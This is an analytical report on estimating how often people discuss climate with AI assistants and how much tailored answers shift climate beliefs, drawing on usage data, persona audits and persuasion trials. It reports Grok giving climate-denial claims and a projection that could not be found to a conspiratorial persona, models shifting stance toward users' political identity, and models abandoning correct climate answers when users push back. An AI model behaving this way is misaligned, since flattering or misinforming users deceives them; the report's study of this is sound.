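The counts also include much that isn't contested science. Climate policy and finance was one of the most common subjects, and many users wanted help with writing. A student who asks for an essay on carbon markets may never ask whether humans cause warming. Such questions are more common on a specialist tool such as *ClimateQ&A* (2024), a chatbot that answers from climate documents, where 43% of questions fell into a broad group that included the causes and evidence of climate change. But people went to that tool to ask about climate, so we can't use its figures to estimate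 how often the subject comes up elsewhere.

More recent data on other subjects give an idea of what would be plausible for climate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 US conversations from one week in September. Velez and colleagues measured how often people brought up various political and economic subjects on the researchers' own platform, but the part of the paper that reports these shares doesn't include climate.

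| Subject | Share of conversations | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Climate | 0.13% and 0.17% | Liu, Xie and Jiang, two older public datasets |
| Immigration | 0.3% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Politics, as the main subject | about 0.5% | *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, April and May 2026 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic, September 2026 |
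| War in Iran | 0.7% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | Velez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Anything touching politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic, September 2026 |

Two of these rows give figures for political conversations on Claude, and one figure is more than ten times the other. The larger figure covers any conversation that touches on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services. The smaller one covers only conversations mainly about politics and public records, which ranked 66th of 189 subjects, tied with home furnishing. The figures also come from different months, but that probably explains little of the gap. When eight states held primaries in May, the share of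 conversations mainly about politics rose by only about 20% in those states.

Counts of climate conversations would show the same kind of gap between a main-subject rule and a "touches on" rule. Someone choosing between a heat pump and a gas furnace might get two sentences about emissions, and that conversation would count as home improvement under the first rule but as climate under the second. A forecaster has to use the same rule for the exposure rate as for the effect of a conversation, so it would be a mistake to multiply a broad count by an effect measured in people who spent ten minutes discussing whether warming is real.

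How often people ask about a topic also depends on timing. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, ten times the share six weeks earlier. About 10% touched on politics, broadly defined. Anthropic's Economic Index found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A heat wave, a hurricane or a climate summit could have a similar effect on climate questions, so a count from one week is not a reliable estimate for the year.

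Sampling error hardly matters in a sample of 250,000 conversations. A subject with a 0.5% share would appear about 1,250 times, giving a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. Researchers could get a much better climate figure by running a climate classifier on a recent sample of that size. In a pilot, Anthropic has already let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR choose their own questions and analyze about 250,000 conversations each without seeing users' identities. The pilot covered only the free and individual paid plans, according to Anthropic's methods appendix, but most personal questions about climate probably come from those plans.

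### AI answers in search results

People also get AI answers about climate without opening a chatbot. In the same February survey, Pew found that 60% of US adults read AI-generated summaries in search results, a larger share than use chatbots (Digital Applied, *Pew 2026*, 2026). AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation inside Google Search, has over a billion monthly users worldwide (Mohan, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, 2026).

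AI summaries are now so common in search results that they can spoil an experiment's comparison group. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared people who discussed climate actions with a chatbot with people who looked up the same subject on Google. The researchers had to build their own version of the search page without AI summaries, because otherwise both groups would have received AI answers.

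Public usage data cover these summaries poorly. Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, for example, excludes them. A forecaster should count them separately from conversations. Most people read a summary for a few seconds and ask nothing further, so it probably has less effect than a conversation. It may also be less tailored, since a search engine doesn't necessarily have access to what someone has told a chatbot. But summaries reach people who would never start a conversation about climate, and they could matter a great deal if search engines began to adapt them to each user's politics.

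### A worked exposure rate

The exposure rate, in climate conversations per adult per month, is the product of three numbers:

exposure rate = share of adults who use assistants × conversations per user per month × share of conversations that touch on climate

Only the first of these comes from a good measurement. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts it at 49%, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question changed slightly. For the other two, this example assumes 20 conversations a month and a climate share of 0.5%:

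0.49 × 20 × 0.005 = 0.049

That is 49 climate conversations a month for every 1,000 adults, or one per adult every 20 months.

Self-reported chatbot use provides a rough check on the assumption of 20 conversations. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 25% of adults used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, and 16% several times a day or more. If these answers mean one, seven and 21 conversations a week, the average user has about 36 a month. That may be too high, because people may return to the same conversation several times in a day and may overstate their use. Anything from 10 to 40 seems reasonable.

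The climate share is less certain. At 0.5%, climate would come up more often than immigration did on Velez and colleagues' platform, and about as often as conversations mainly about politics do on Claude. That seems too high for direct questions about climate science, but it could be right for conversations that touch on climate. The older public datasets suggest about 0.15%. A share of 1% is probably close to the upper limit outside a major climate event, because climate would then make up about a sixth of all Claude conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues.

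| Case | Conversations per user per month (assumed) | Share touching on climate (assumed) | Climate conversations per adult per month | One per adult every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.15% | 0.007 | 11 years |
| Central | 20 | 0.5% | 0.049 | 20 months |
| High | 40 | 1% | 0.196 | 5 months |

The high case is 27 times the low one. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what share of conversations are about climate, so a better count of those conversations would improve the forecast more than another survey of who uses chatbots. The figures will also go out of date quickly if use keeps growing as it has since 2024.

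The number of people who discuss climate with an AI assistant depends on how the conversations are spread among users. In the central case, the average user has 1.2 climate conversations a year. If these were spread at random, 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70%, of users would have at least one, which is about a third of all adults. If one user in ten had all of them, those users would average 12 each, and only about 5% of adults would have any. Twelve conversations with one person are unlikely to change average opinion as much as one conversation with each of twelve people, so a forecaster needs to know how the conversations are distributed as well as the average per user.

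### Who asks

An assistant mostly answers what the user types, so people usually get climate information from it only if they are interested enough to ask. Television news, by contrast, shows climate stories to viewers who tuned in for something else. Only 13% of US adults in Pew's survey used chatbots to get news, compared with about four in ten who used them to search for information, according to the summary republished by the Social Science Research Council.

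Velez and colleagues therefore expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged. For climate, they would come disproportionately from the Alarmed and the Dismissive, who hold their views most firmly. Neither group is likely to be looking for a reason to change their minds. An Alarmed person might want arguments to use on a relative, and a Dismissive person might want to catch the assistant in a mistake.

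A reader who commented on *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* suggested that people ask about things they aren't yet sure of, which would make the answers more influential. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that during the midterms people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judges and ballot measures than in better-known contests. Most people have heard plenty about climate change, so a question about whether it is real may be more like a question about a presidential candidate. But a Cautious homeowner who has never thought about flood risk could be undecided about it.

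Other people ask about climate because they have to, such as students writing essays and employees preparing sustainability reports. The many writing requests in the public datasets suggest that these people make up a good part of those who ask. They may have no strong views about climate and may pay less attention to the argument than someone who asked out of curiosity, though students may pay more if they have to defend it in class.

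Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) found that 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. But across the eight countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2025, people over 55 were more likely than younger people to have come across climate news in the past week. Following climate news is therefore a poor stand-in for asking an assistant about climate.

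### Connecting conversations to opinion segments

None of these usage figures shows how often each segment asks about climate. A company can see that someone asked about sea level, but its published data don't show whether that person was Alarmed or Doubtful. Guessing a person's segment from the wording of the question would be circular, because the people whose prompts reveal their views are also the people an assistant can most easily tailor its answers to.

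One solution is to survey people and have them donate their logs. A researcher could ask the four questions of SASSY, the short Six Americas survey, and count the climate conversations in each person's history. But these conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 users each donate a year of logs, with 20 conversations a month. If 0.5% of their 240,000 conversations were about climate, there would be 1,200 climate conversations. If 7% of donors were Dismissive, as in the 2008 survey, and asked about climate as often as everyone else, they would account for 84 of these. If the climate share were 0.15%, they would account for only 25, too few to estimate their rate with any precision.

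Donors are also unlikely to be typical. People who distrust universities may refuse, and they are probably overrepresented among the Dismissive. The privacy risk is high because a year of logs can include medical questions, work documents and details about other people who never agreed to take part. Researchers could reduce this risk by running the classifier on the donor's computer and collecting only the number of climate conversations, but then nobody could check the classifier's labels.

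Velez and colleagues did not need donated conversations because they gave participants a new assistant and collected both their conversations and their survey answers. A climate study could do the same. If it also paid people to keep chatting, as theirs did, it could show which segments ask about climate more than others, but it would be a poor measure of how much people ask when they aren't paid.

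A company could instead ask its own users the segment questions. Anthropic did something similar with questions about work, linking the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's recent sessions. Such a group can differ greatly from the public. Only 12% of Anthropic's sample were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The company also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removed light users.

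Twenty sessions per person are also too few to study climate questions. If 0.5% of sessions touch on climate, the chance that none of a person's twenty does is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. The whole sample would contain at most 970 climate sessions, so the company would have to look at much more of each person's history. It would also hold a record of its users' climate views, which is the information an assistant would need to tailor its answers. The company would have to keep the survey answers out of the assistant's memory, to protect users and because the survey could otherwise change the assistant's answers that researchers wanted to study.

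Statistical matching needs no new personal data. A forecaster takes the rate of asking in each demographic group from one source and the mix of opinion segments in each group from another, then combines them. This would account for older people using chatbots less. But it assumes that within a group, such as women aged 30 to 49, people in every segment ask equally often. If half of a group accept that humans cause warming and half don't, and the group averages 0.05 climate conversations a month, matching assigns 0.05 to both halves, though the true rates could be 0.09 and 0.01. Adding more demographic detail would help only a little, because demographics predict climate opinion only weakly.

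Comparing states has a similar weakness. A forecaster could compare climate opinion in each state with the public version of Anthropic's Economic Index, which breaks conversations down by month and state. But if people in states with many Alarmed residents ask more about climate, the extra questions could be coming from skeptical residents of those states.

The methods work better together. A small study of donated logs might find that Alarmed people ask about climate three times as often as Cautious people of the same age. A forecaster could then apply that ratio within each age group and scale the rates so that their average matches the overall rate from company data. This would work even if donors asked far more often than the public, as long as the ratio between segments was the same among people who refused to donate.

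## How much answers change with who is asking

A climate conversation adds to the effect of tailoring only if another user would have received a different answer. Researchers measure this difference in audits by putting the same questions to a model under several user profiles and comparing the replies. The results so far vary widely between models. Global Witness found the sharpest contrast in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). Meta AI gave a conspiracy-minded user and a conventional one much the same climate information, while xAI's Grok directed the conspiracy-minded user to climate deniers.

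### How an audit works

An auditor writes personas, which are short descriptions of invented users. A persona can state a climate opinion ("I think warming is natural") or only hint at one ("I vote Republican"). The auditor gives each persona to the model as a first message, as custom instructions or through stored memory, and then asks the same questions in fresh conversations. The auditor also asks them without a persona to get the standard answer. A persona with irrelevant details, such as a love of chess, is a helpful comparison too, because any extra text can change an answer a little.

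Each answer needs a score for accuracy and another for stance, meaning which side the answer favors overall. Stance needs its own score because an answer like the rancher's four paragraphs on natural cycles can lean toward doubt without containing anything false. The scorer, whether a person or another model, shouldn't know which persona received which answer.

The auditor then has to separate differences between personas from chance. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same persona gets a somewhat different answer each time. Suppose stance runs from −10 to +10, and repeated answers to one question have an SD of 2 points. If each persona gets n answers, the standard error of the difference between two personas is:

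standard error = SD × √(2 ÷ n)

With one answer per persona, the standard error of the difference between two personas is 2.8 points, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. With 50 answers per persona, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the same difference would be clear. Measuring a difference to within half a point either way takes about 120 answers per persona. Even then, the auditor has tested only one question, and a model that answers consistently across personas on the cause of warming may not do so on electric cars.

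Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes answers easier to reproduce, but people who use an assistant usually get answers generated with some randomness. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes to 31 models and found that answers varied by around 5% on average even at a temperature of 0.1.

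### Personas that never mentioned climate

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two user personas during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. One persona disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and vaccines were dangerous, and trusted online influencers. The other held the opposite views and trusted institutions and mainstream media. Neither description mentioned climate, so a chatbot that adapted its climate answers had to guess the user's views on the subject. The testers used new accounts and a clean browser, gave the persona in the first message, and asked seven questions in a fixed order, including whether to worry more about climate or the economy and whom to trust on climate.

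Grok gave the conventional persona reasonable information and recommended climate scientists and journalists. It told the conspiratorial persona that the climate "crisis" was uncertain and that "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain." It also cited a United Nations projection that net zero policies would cause a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030, but Global Witness could not find that projection. It recommended "climate truth-tellers," including several whom Desmog, a group that tracks climate misinformation, lists as misinformers.

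ChatGPT's answers changed less. It recommended some of the same kinds of people to the conspiratorial persona, but first stressed the scientific consensus and then warned that scientists dispute many of these people's claims. Meta AI recommended similar people and institutions to both personas.

Global Witness reports no repeated runs or numerical scores, so forecasters can't use its audit to estimate how large the difference was. Grok's answers changed in the same direction on several questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A user who says they trust influencers and then asks for trustworthy people has more or less asked for influencers, which may explain part of the change, but it can't explain why Grok called the climate crisis uncertain.

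The conspiratorial persona is also an extreme case. The Australian segment study found that many climate skeptics are keen on vaccines, so they will often give an assistant no such hint, or the opposite one. Models may also misjudge users' climate views. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models overestimate concern among less-concerned groups and underestimate it among more-concerned groups. An assistant that adapted to such a guess would tailor its answer less than one that adapted to the user's actual view.

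Grok's standard answer also matters. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes what happened when Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok about climate. Grok cited findings from two US science agencies on the risks of warming, but set them against claims from people who play those risks down. A reporter who tried later got a similar answer. If everyone gets that answer, it misinforms people but isn't tailored to them. It would also make the measured effect of tailoring smaller, because a skeptic's answer would differ less from the standard one.

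### Custom instructions and memory

Most real users don't introduce themselves with a list of beliefs, so Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, which carry information from one conversation to the next. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four statements typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. They set up each persona once with custom instructions and once with memory, and added a fifth version with neither. They asked all five versions the same eight questions.

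ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they had to discuss each subject with it until it saved something. It kept giving arguments against the Republican persona's views on vaccination and diversity programs, and saved them only after an explicit instruction to remember them. Memory may therefore store some political views more readily than others, although the feature has changed since then.

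When asked how climate change affects the world, ChatGPT gave every version of the persona much the same answer. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured overlap as the share of distinct words across two answers that appeared in both. The Republican and Democratic answers overlapped by 0.31 when the persona was supplied through memory and 0.35 when it was supplied through custom instructions. When the persona stayed the same and only the feature changed, the answers overlapped by 0.30 for the Republican and 0.34 for the Democrat. Changing the persona's politics therefore made no more difference than changing the feature.

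The answers differed more when the question didn't mention climate. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT put climate change first for both Democratic personas and when there was no persona. It put environmental degradation third for the Republican persona with memory, but left it out for the Republican persona with custom instructions, listing technological disruption and misinformation instead. Measuring word overlap would not have revealed this difference, because overlap was about as high between the two parties as within them.

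This is tailoring by emphasis, and it would be hard to call any of the lists false. An audit limited to factual climate questions would miss it. But the change in climate's rank could be partly chance, because the researchers asked this question only once per version. When they repeated their question about recent news on another day, the same account mostly got different stories. They found no consistent difference between memory and custom instructions, but with so few answers they could have detected only a large one.

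### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user's profile often contains both a political identity and an opinion, and an audit that supplies the two together can't show which one changed the answer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) separated them in a two-by-two experiment. Each of 13 models commented on short news items with no information about the user, with only an identity, with only an opinion, and with both. The identities were nine political types from a Pew Research Center classification of Americans, and the opinions were first-person arguments for the left or the right.

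The news items covered 450 policy dilemmas in five areas, including energy, and each gave evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality standards had raised new renewable energy investments by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then compared each score with the score for the same item without user information.

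When told only a user's identity, all 13 models shifted their answers toward the politics they associated with that user. The models that shifted most in response to identity tended to shift least toward a stated opinion (correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning identities, yet moved away from opinions that users stated. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed by only 4.6 points between identities and by 10.3 between stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi K2.5 as one of the safer models.

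When a user gave both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model. Adding the separate shifts would have predicted 6.6 to 10.5 points, so a forecaster who audits identity and opinion separately can't simply add the results. Sometimes identity had a larger effect than the stated opinion. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B answered about 7 points further to the right than they did without any information about the user.

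The scoring models also recorded how the comments favored one side:

| Information about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity only | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion only | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

An identity label caused fewer visible faults in the answers than an opinion did, but it still clearly shifted their stance. Readers would find this slant harder to notice, especially if they never asked for it.

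These shifts are too large to use directly in a climate forecast. The questions were about policy, where no answer is simply correct, and a model may vary its answers less on what causes warming. The prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with the given background and asked for an opinion, which invites more tailoring than a normal chat does. Fu and colleagues think their numbers could instead be too low, because models may yield more to the user's views in a longer conversation. The scores are also uncertain, as the models' average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63 in a check of 100 comments.

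### When the user argues back

A model can also change its answer because the user disputes it. Researchers at UNESCO and University College London tested this for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. They asked up to 33 models neutral climate questions, and the models got about 90% right (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). They then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models, first with simple disagreement and then with claimed expertise and invented evidence.

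Every model gave way on some answers, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a republished UN News article. Some models ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, as Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. (Kitson applies that figure to the models, but it refers to the changed answers.)

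A fall of 33 points would take a model that starts at 90% down to 57%. If eight-tenths of the fall comes after the first objection, one "I don't think that's right" would account for about 26 points. Some of that could happen without sycophancy, since a model asked the same question twice won't always give the same answer. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so any random change could only make them worse. A neutral second request, such as "please answer again," would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

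Users who argue with a correct answer can see the model abandon it, because they have already read it. If the model tailors its answer from the start without being asked, they never see the standard version and have no reason to suspect that one exists.

A model that backs down equally often for anyone who objects could still give skeptics less accurate answers, because they have more reason to object to correct ones. Suppose 20% of the Dismissive and 2% of the Alarmed object once to a correct answer, and accuracy falls by 26 points after an objection. Average accuracy at the end of the conversation would then fall by 5.2 points for the Dismissive and 0.5 for the Alarmed. The forecast compares tailored answers with a scenario in which everyone gets the same claims, so this difference is part of the effect it estimates. A forecaster should still keep it separate from unrequested tailoring,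 because it depends on how often people object, and a company could fix one problem without fixing the other.

The report also found that accuracy varied by language, independently of any guessing or disagreement. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) notes that the researchers tested five models in 13 languages, and that accuracy averaged 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili. An audit in English would therefore give the wrong starting point for forecasting opinion in Kenya.

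### When a different answer is a better one

Some differences between the answers users get are justified. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* gives the example of electric cars. Buying one can cut a driver's emissions, but it isn't a useful recommendation for someone who has no car, because living without one saves more. The paper argues that generic lists of climate actions have limited value for this reason. An assistant that knows how a person travels and heats their home can give better advice without changing what it says about the science.

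The same is true of the examples in an explanation, such as drought for the rancher. Even Global Witness accepts this. Its campaigners said in a release covered by Common Dreams (2025) that chatbots should be able to give personalized information without endorsing misleading claims or unreliable sources.

An auditor can let the examples vary from reader to reader by listing, before the test, the claims that every answer to a question should contain. For "Are humans causing global warming?" the list might include that humans are the main cause and that scientists overwhelmingly agree. An answer given to a skeptic then loses points if it leaves out the scientific agreement, even if everything else in it is true. This method works less well for advice, where the right answer depends on the person.

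*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports a test with 28,800 prompts in which models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing course of action than changing it, even when the existing course was bad for the climate. If the ratio compares how often each kind of advice appeared, about 88% of the answers that recommended one or the other favored the status quo.

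A general lean toward telling people to keep doing what they do could produce different advice for different people, even if the model doesn't guess anyone's politics. An assistant with this lean would tell a driver to keep driving and a cyclist to keep cycling. Whether that widens the opinion gap depends on whether people change their beliefs to match their habits. The ratio can't show whether a persona would strengthen or weaken the lean, so it belongs in the description of the standard answer until someone tests that.

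### Models that barely change, and audits that go out of date

Like Meta AI, GPT-5.2 is a counterexample to the idea that assistants tell people what they want to hear. Kunkel and colleagues asked three models survey questions about environmental feelings and beliefs, with each scored from 0 to 10. They then repeated the questions after statements such as "I am a CFO" and measured how far the pair of scores moved. Over six professional roles, the average distance was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because a distance can't be negative, random variation alone would produce one above zero, so the true movement of GPT-5.2 may be even smaller.

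*EcoEval* (Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes) also found substantial differences in sycophancy among eight commercial models in tests of how they handled climate facts and misinformation, so a forecaster can't apply one model's result to AI models in general.

The ranking also doesn't necessarily carry over from one test to another. ChatGPT treated the Global Witness personas differently, while a GPT model's answers hardly varied in the German survey, but the two tests used different products, questions and personas. Kunkel and colleagues accessed models through programming interfaces or ran them on their own computers, which leaves out the memory, web search and hidden company instructions that shape answers in a consumer app.

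An even bigger problem is that an audit from one year is a poor guide to how much models will tailor their answers the next. Companies replace models within months and can change a model's instructions or memory without announcing it. GPT-4o, which Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested, is several generations old, and the models in the German study also have newer successors. An audit's most lasting result may be how much tailoring varies between models, which gives forecasters a plausible range for an untested model.

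Repeating the audit every month with the same personas and questions would help. The auditor should save all the answers so that, if the scoring model is replaced, the new one can score the old answers too. Otherwise a change in the scorer could look like a change in the assistants.

### From an audit to a number for each segment

To use an audit in a forecast, we need a persona for each opinion segment. The closest existing work is the German study, which included five attitude types from a national survey, ranging from people who campaign for the environment to those who oppose environmental policy. It tested how well three models could reproduce each type's answers, and they missed the real groups' positions by about 2 points on average. A forecaster needs to know what a model would tell a person of each type who asked about climate, which the study did not measure.

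An auditor could use real survey answers to write several personas for each of the Six Americas segments. One version should state the segment's climate views openly, to give a rough upper limit on how much a model's answers change with the user. Another should contain only what an assistant might plausibly have stored, such as a job, a town and some earlier questions, because this is a better guide to ordinary use.

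For each model, the auditor subtracts the average stance score without a persona from the average score with it. The forecaster then weights the models:

stance difference for a segment = sum over all models of [model's share of the segment's users × (average score with persona − average score without persona)]

In this invented example, a higher score means an answer conveys more strongly that humans cause warming. Model A has 60% of users, B has 30% and C has 10%.

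| Segment | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted stance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.40 |
| Concerned | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Cautious | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Disengaged | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Doubtful | −0.2 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.82 |
| Dismissive | −0.3 | −1.5 | −6.0 | −1.23 |

Model C has only a tenth of the users but accounts for nearly half of the difference for the Dismissive, so the result is sensitive to who uses which model. If 45% of Dismissive users chose A, 25% chose B and 30% chose C, their weighted difference would be −2.31, almost double. Market shares for the whole population would not show this, so a survey of chatbot use should ask about both climate views and the assistant people use most. Each assistant's share of climate conversations would be a better measure still, because some people use one assistant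 for work and another for everything else.

These figures also assume that the assistant always has the information in the persona. If it has that information in only 40% of the Dismissive users' climate conversations, and gives the standard answer in the rest, the difference shrinks from −1.23 to −0.49. Results from an audit of real users' accounts would not need this adjustment, because they would already include people whose assistants have no information about them.

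The weighted difference measures how much answers change, in points on the answer scale, so it can't be read as a change in opinion. A 1-point change in an answer might change its reader's opinion by much less, or not at all.

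## What a single AI conversation does to climate beliefs

To estimate how much a difference between AI answers changes opinion, a forecaster needs experiments that compare people who received an answer with similar people who didn't. Several teams have run such experiments on climate, and in most of them, one conversation or article moved people a little toward the scientific consensus. But nearly all of these experiments used text that argued against what skeptics believe, while tailored answers mostly lean toward what the user believes.

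### Conversations with skeptics

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked participants to describe their main reservation about climate change. Among the 1,947 people who had one, the most common were that the causes are natural (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would hurt the economy (8%). The researchers randomly split these people into three groups. The first discussed their reservation with a model whose goal was to address it. The second discussed an unrelated topic, and the third did the same but then read a standard message about the scientific consensus.

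The climate conversation made people less convinced of their reservations, while the consensus message had no significant effect on those reservations. Both made people's general attitudes more pro-climate, but the conversation had a larger effect, particularly on willingness to make sacrifices.

Many of these reservations are not about contested science, since someone who feels overwhelmed may have accepted the science all along. Only about 290 participants gave natural causes as their main objection, or just under 100 per group if the groups were equal in size. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.28 SD, so even a trial with nearly 2,000 people gives only a rough estimate of the effect on those who doubt that humans cause warming.

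Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland found that conversations with ChatGPT changed skeptics' views, but the effects were small and inconsistent, according to *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, Scimex's summary of their paper in *Nature Climate Change*. The comparison group may partly explain why the effects were smaller than in the first trial. That group read a press release about a climate science report, as Remshard and colleagues note in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. If the press release raised acceptance of the science by 2 points and the conversation raised it by 3, the trial would show an effect of only 1 point.

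In late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a team recruited more than 3,000 people to chat with GPT-3 about climate change or Black Lives Matter. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that the quarter of participants who agreed least with the scientific consensus moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale. They also rated the chatbot at least half a point lower than other participants did on a five-point scale. A company that trained its models on satisfaction ratings would have a reason to make the answers more agreeable.

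Some of that 6% would probably have appeared without the chatbot. The lowest quarter of a bell-shaped distribution averages 1.27 SD below the mean. If a tenth of the variation in answers is careless error, people in that quarter will score about a tenth closer to the mean, or 0.13 SD, when they answer again. On a scale whose SD is a fifth of its length, that is 2.5% of the scale, or about two-fifths of the reported shift.

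### What people learn from plain text

An AI's answer to a climate question usually resembles a short article more than a debate, so trials of written text are a useful guide to its effect. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,000 US climate skeptics for *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. Two-thirds read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, each up to 500 words long. The rest read about something unrelated, such as space exploration.

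Reading one article moved skeptics' climate beliefs toward the science by more than 0.2 standard deviations (SD). If the SD among skeptics is 15 points on a 100-point scale, that is about 3 points. Climate advocates in an earlier survey expected such articles to have no effect on skeptics, and skeptics expected them to backfire. But the researchers had picked the 60 articles that raters thought most persuasive, so a typical article might do less. Overall, the articles didn't change support for climate policies, intended behavior or donations of real money.

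*Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) tested tailoring at an earlier step, when people decide what to read. A model rewrote the headlines of climate articles so that they wouldn't clash with the views of someone who thinks the climate isn't changing. For example, "Inside the Giant 'Sky Rivers' Swelling with Climate Change" became "Chasing the Storm: Scientists Fly into Atmospheric Rivers to Improve Forecasts." The researchers showed 2,000 Americans, including 469 skeptics, a simulated news feed with either the original or the rewritten headlines.

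Skeptics were 11 percentage points more likely to upvote a climate story under a rewritten headline. They were also 7 points more likely to bookmark one, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants then read one climate article they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved toward the science by 0.8 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the question, and the shift did not clearly differ between the two kinds of headline. Everyone read about climate and saw their earlier ratings before revising them, so some of the shift may reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

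This kind of tailoring can bring accurate information to people who would otherwise avoid it, but it is hard to do without distorting the information. An earlier test removed 11 of the 58 rewritten headlines, and a professional fact-checker then rejected 19 of the remaining 47 as not accurate or relevant enough. No fact-checker reviews an ordinary assistant's answers before the user reads them.

A conversation with an AI often moves people more than a written message does. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved British adults' political opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 9.0. With GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. The gap was wider in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which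 reports two experiments on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and most of that advantage remained in comparison with a static list of information.

### When the user asks the questions

In most of these trials, researchers chose the subject and told the model to persuade. Remshard and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use by letting participants start the conversation themselves, to learn which actions reduce emissions most. The participants didn't know a test would follow. All 1,201 were Americans already concerned about climate change, so the trial measured practical knowledge and motivation among people who mostly accept the science.

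One group used a chatbot with added climate knowledge and instructions to personalize its advice. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. The table shows the personalized climate chatbot's advantage over each alternative in standard deviations (SD). An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

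| Compared with | Ranking the impact of actions | Intention to take high-impact actions | Support for climate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.20* | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Web search | 0.16 | 0.22* | 0.01 |

The specialized chatbot helped people rank actions better than an ordinary one did, but it was not clearly better than a web search. Policy support was already high in every group and hardly changed. Remshard and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of personalization from that of the added climate knowledge.

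Other trials suggest that a model can teach people accurate facts even when it isn't instructed to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with a total of 2,858 people on subjects including climate change and Covid-19. Looking things up with a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the web did.

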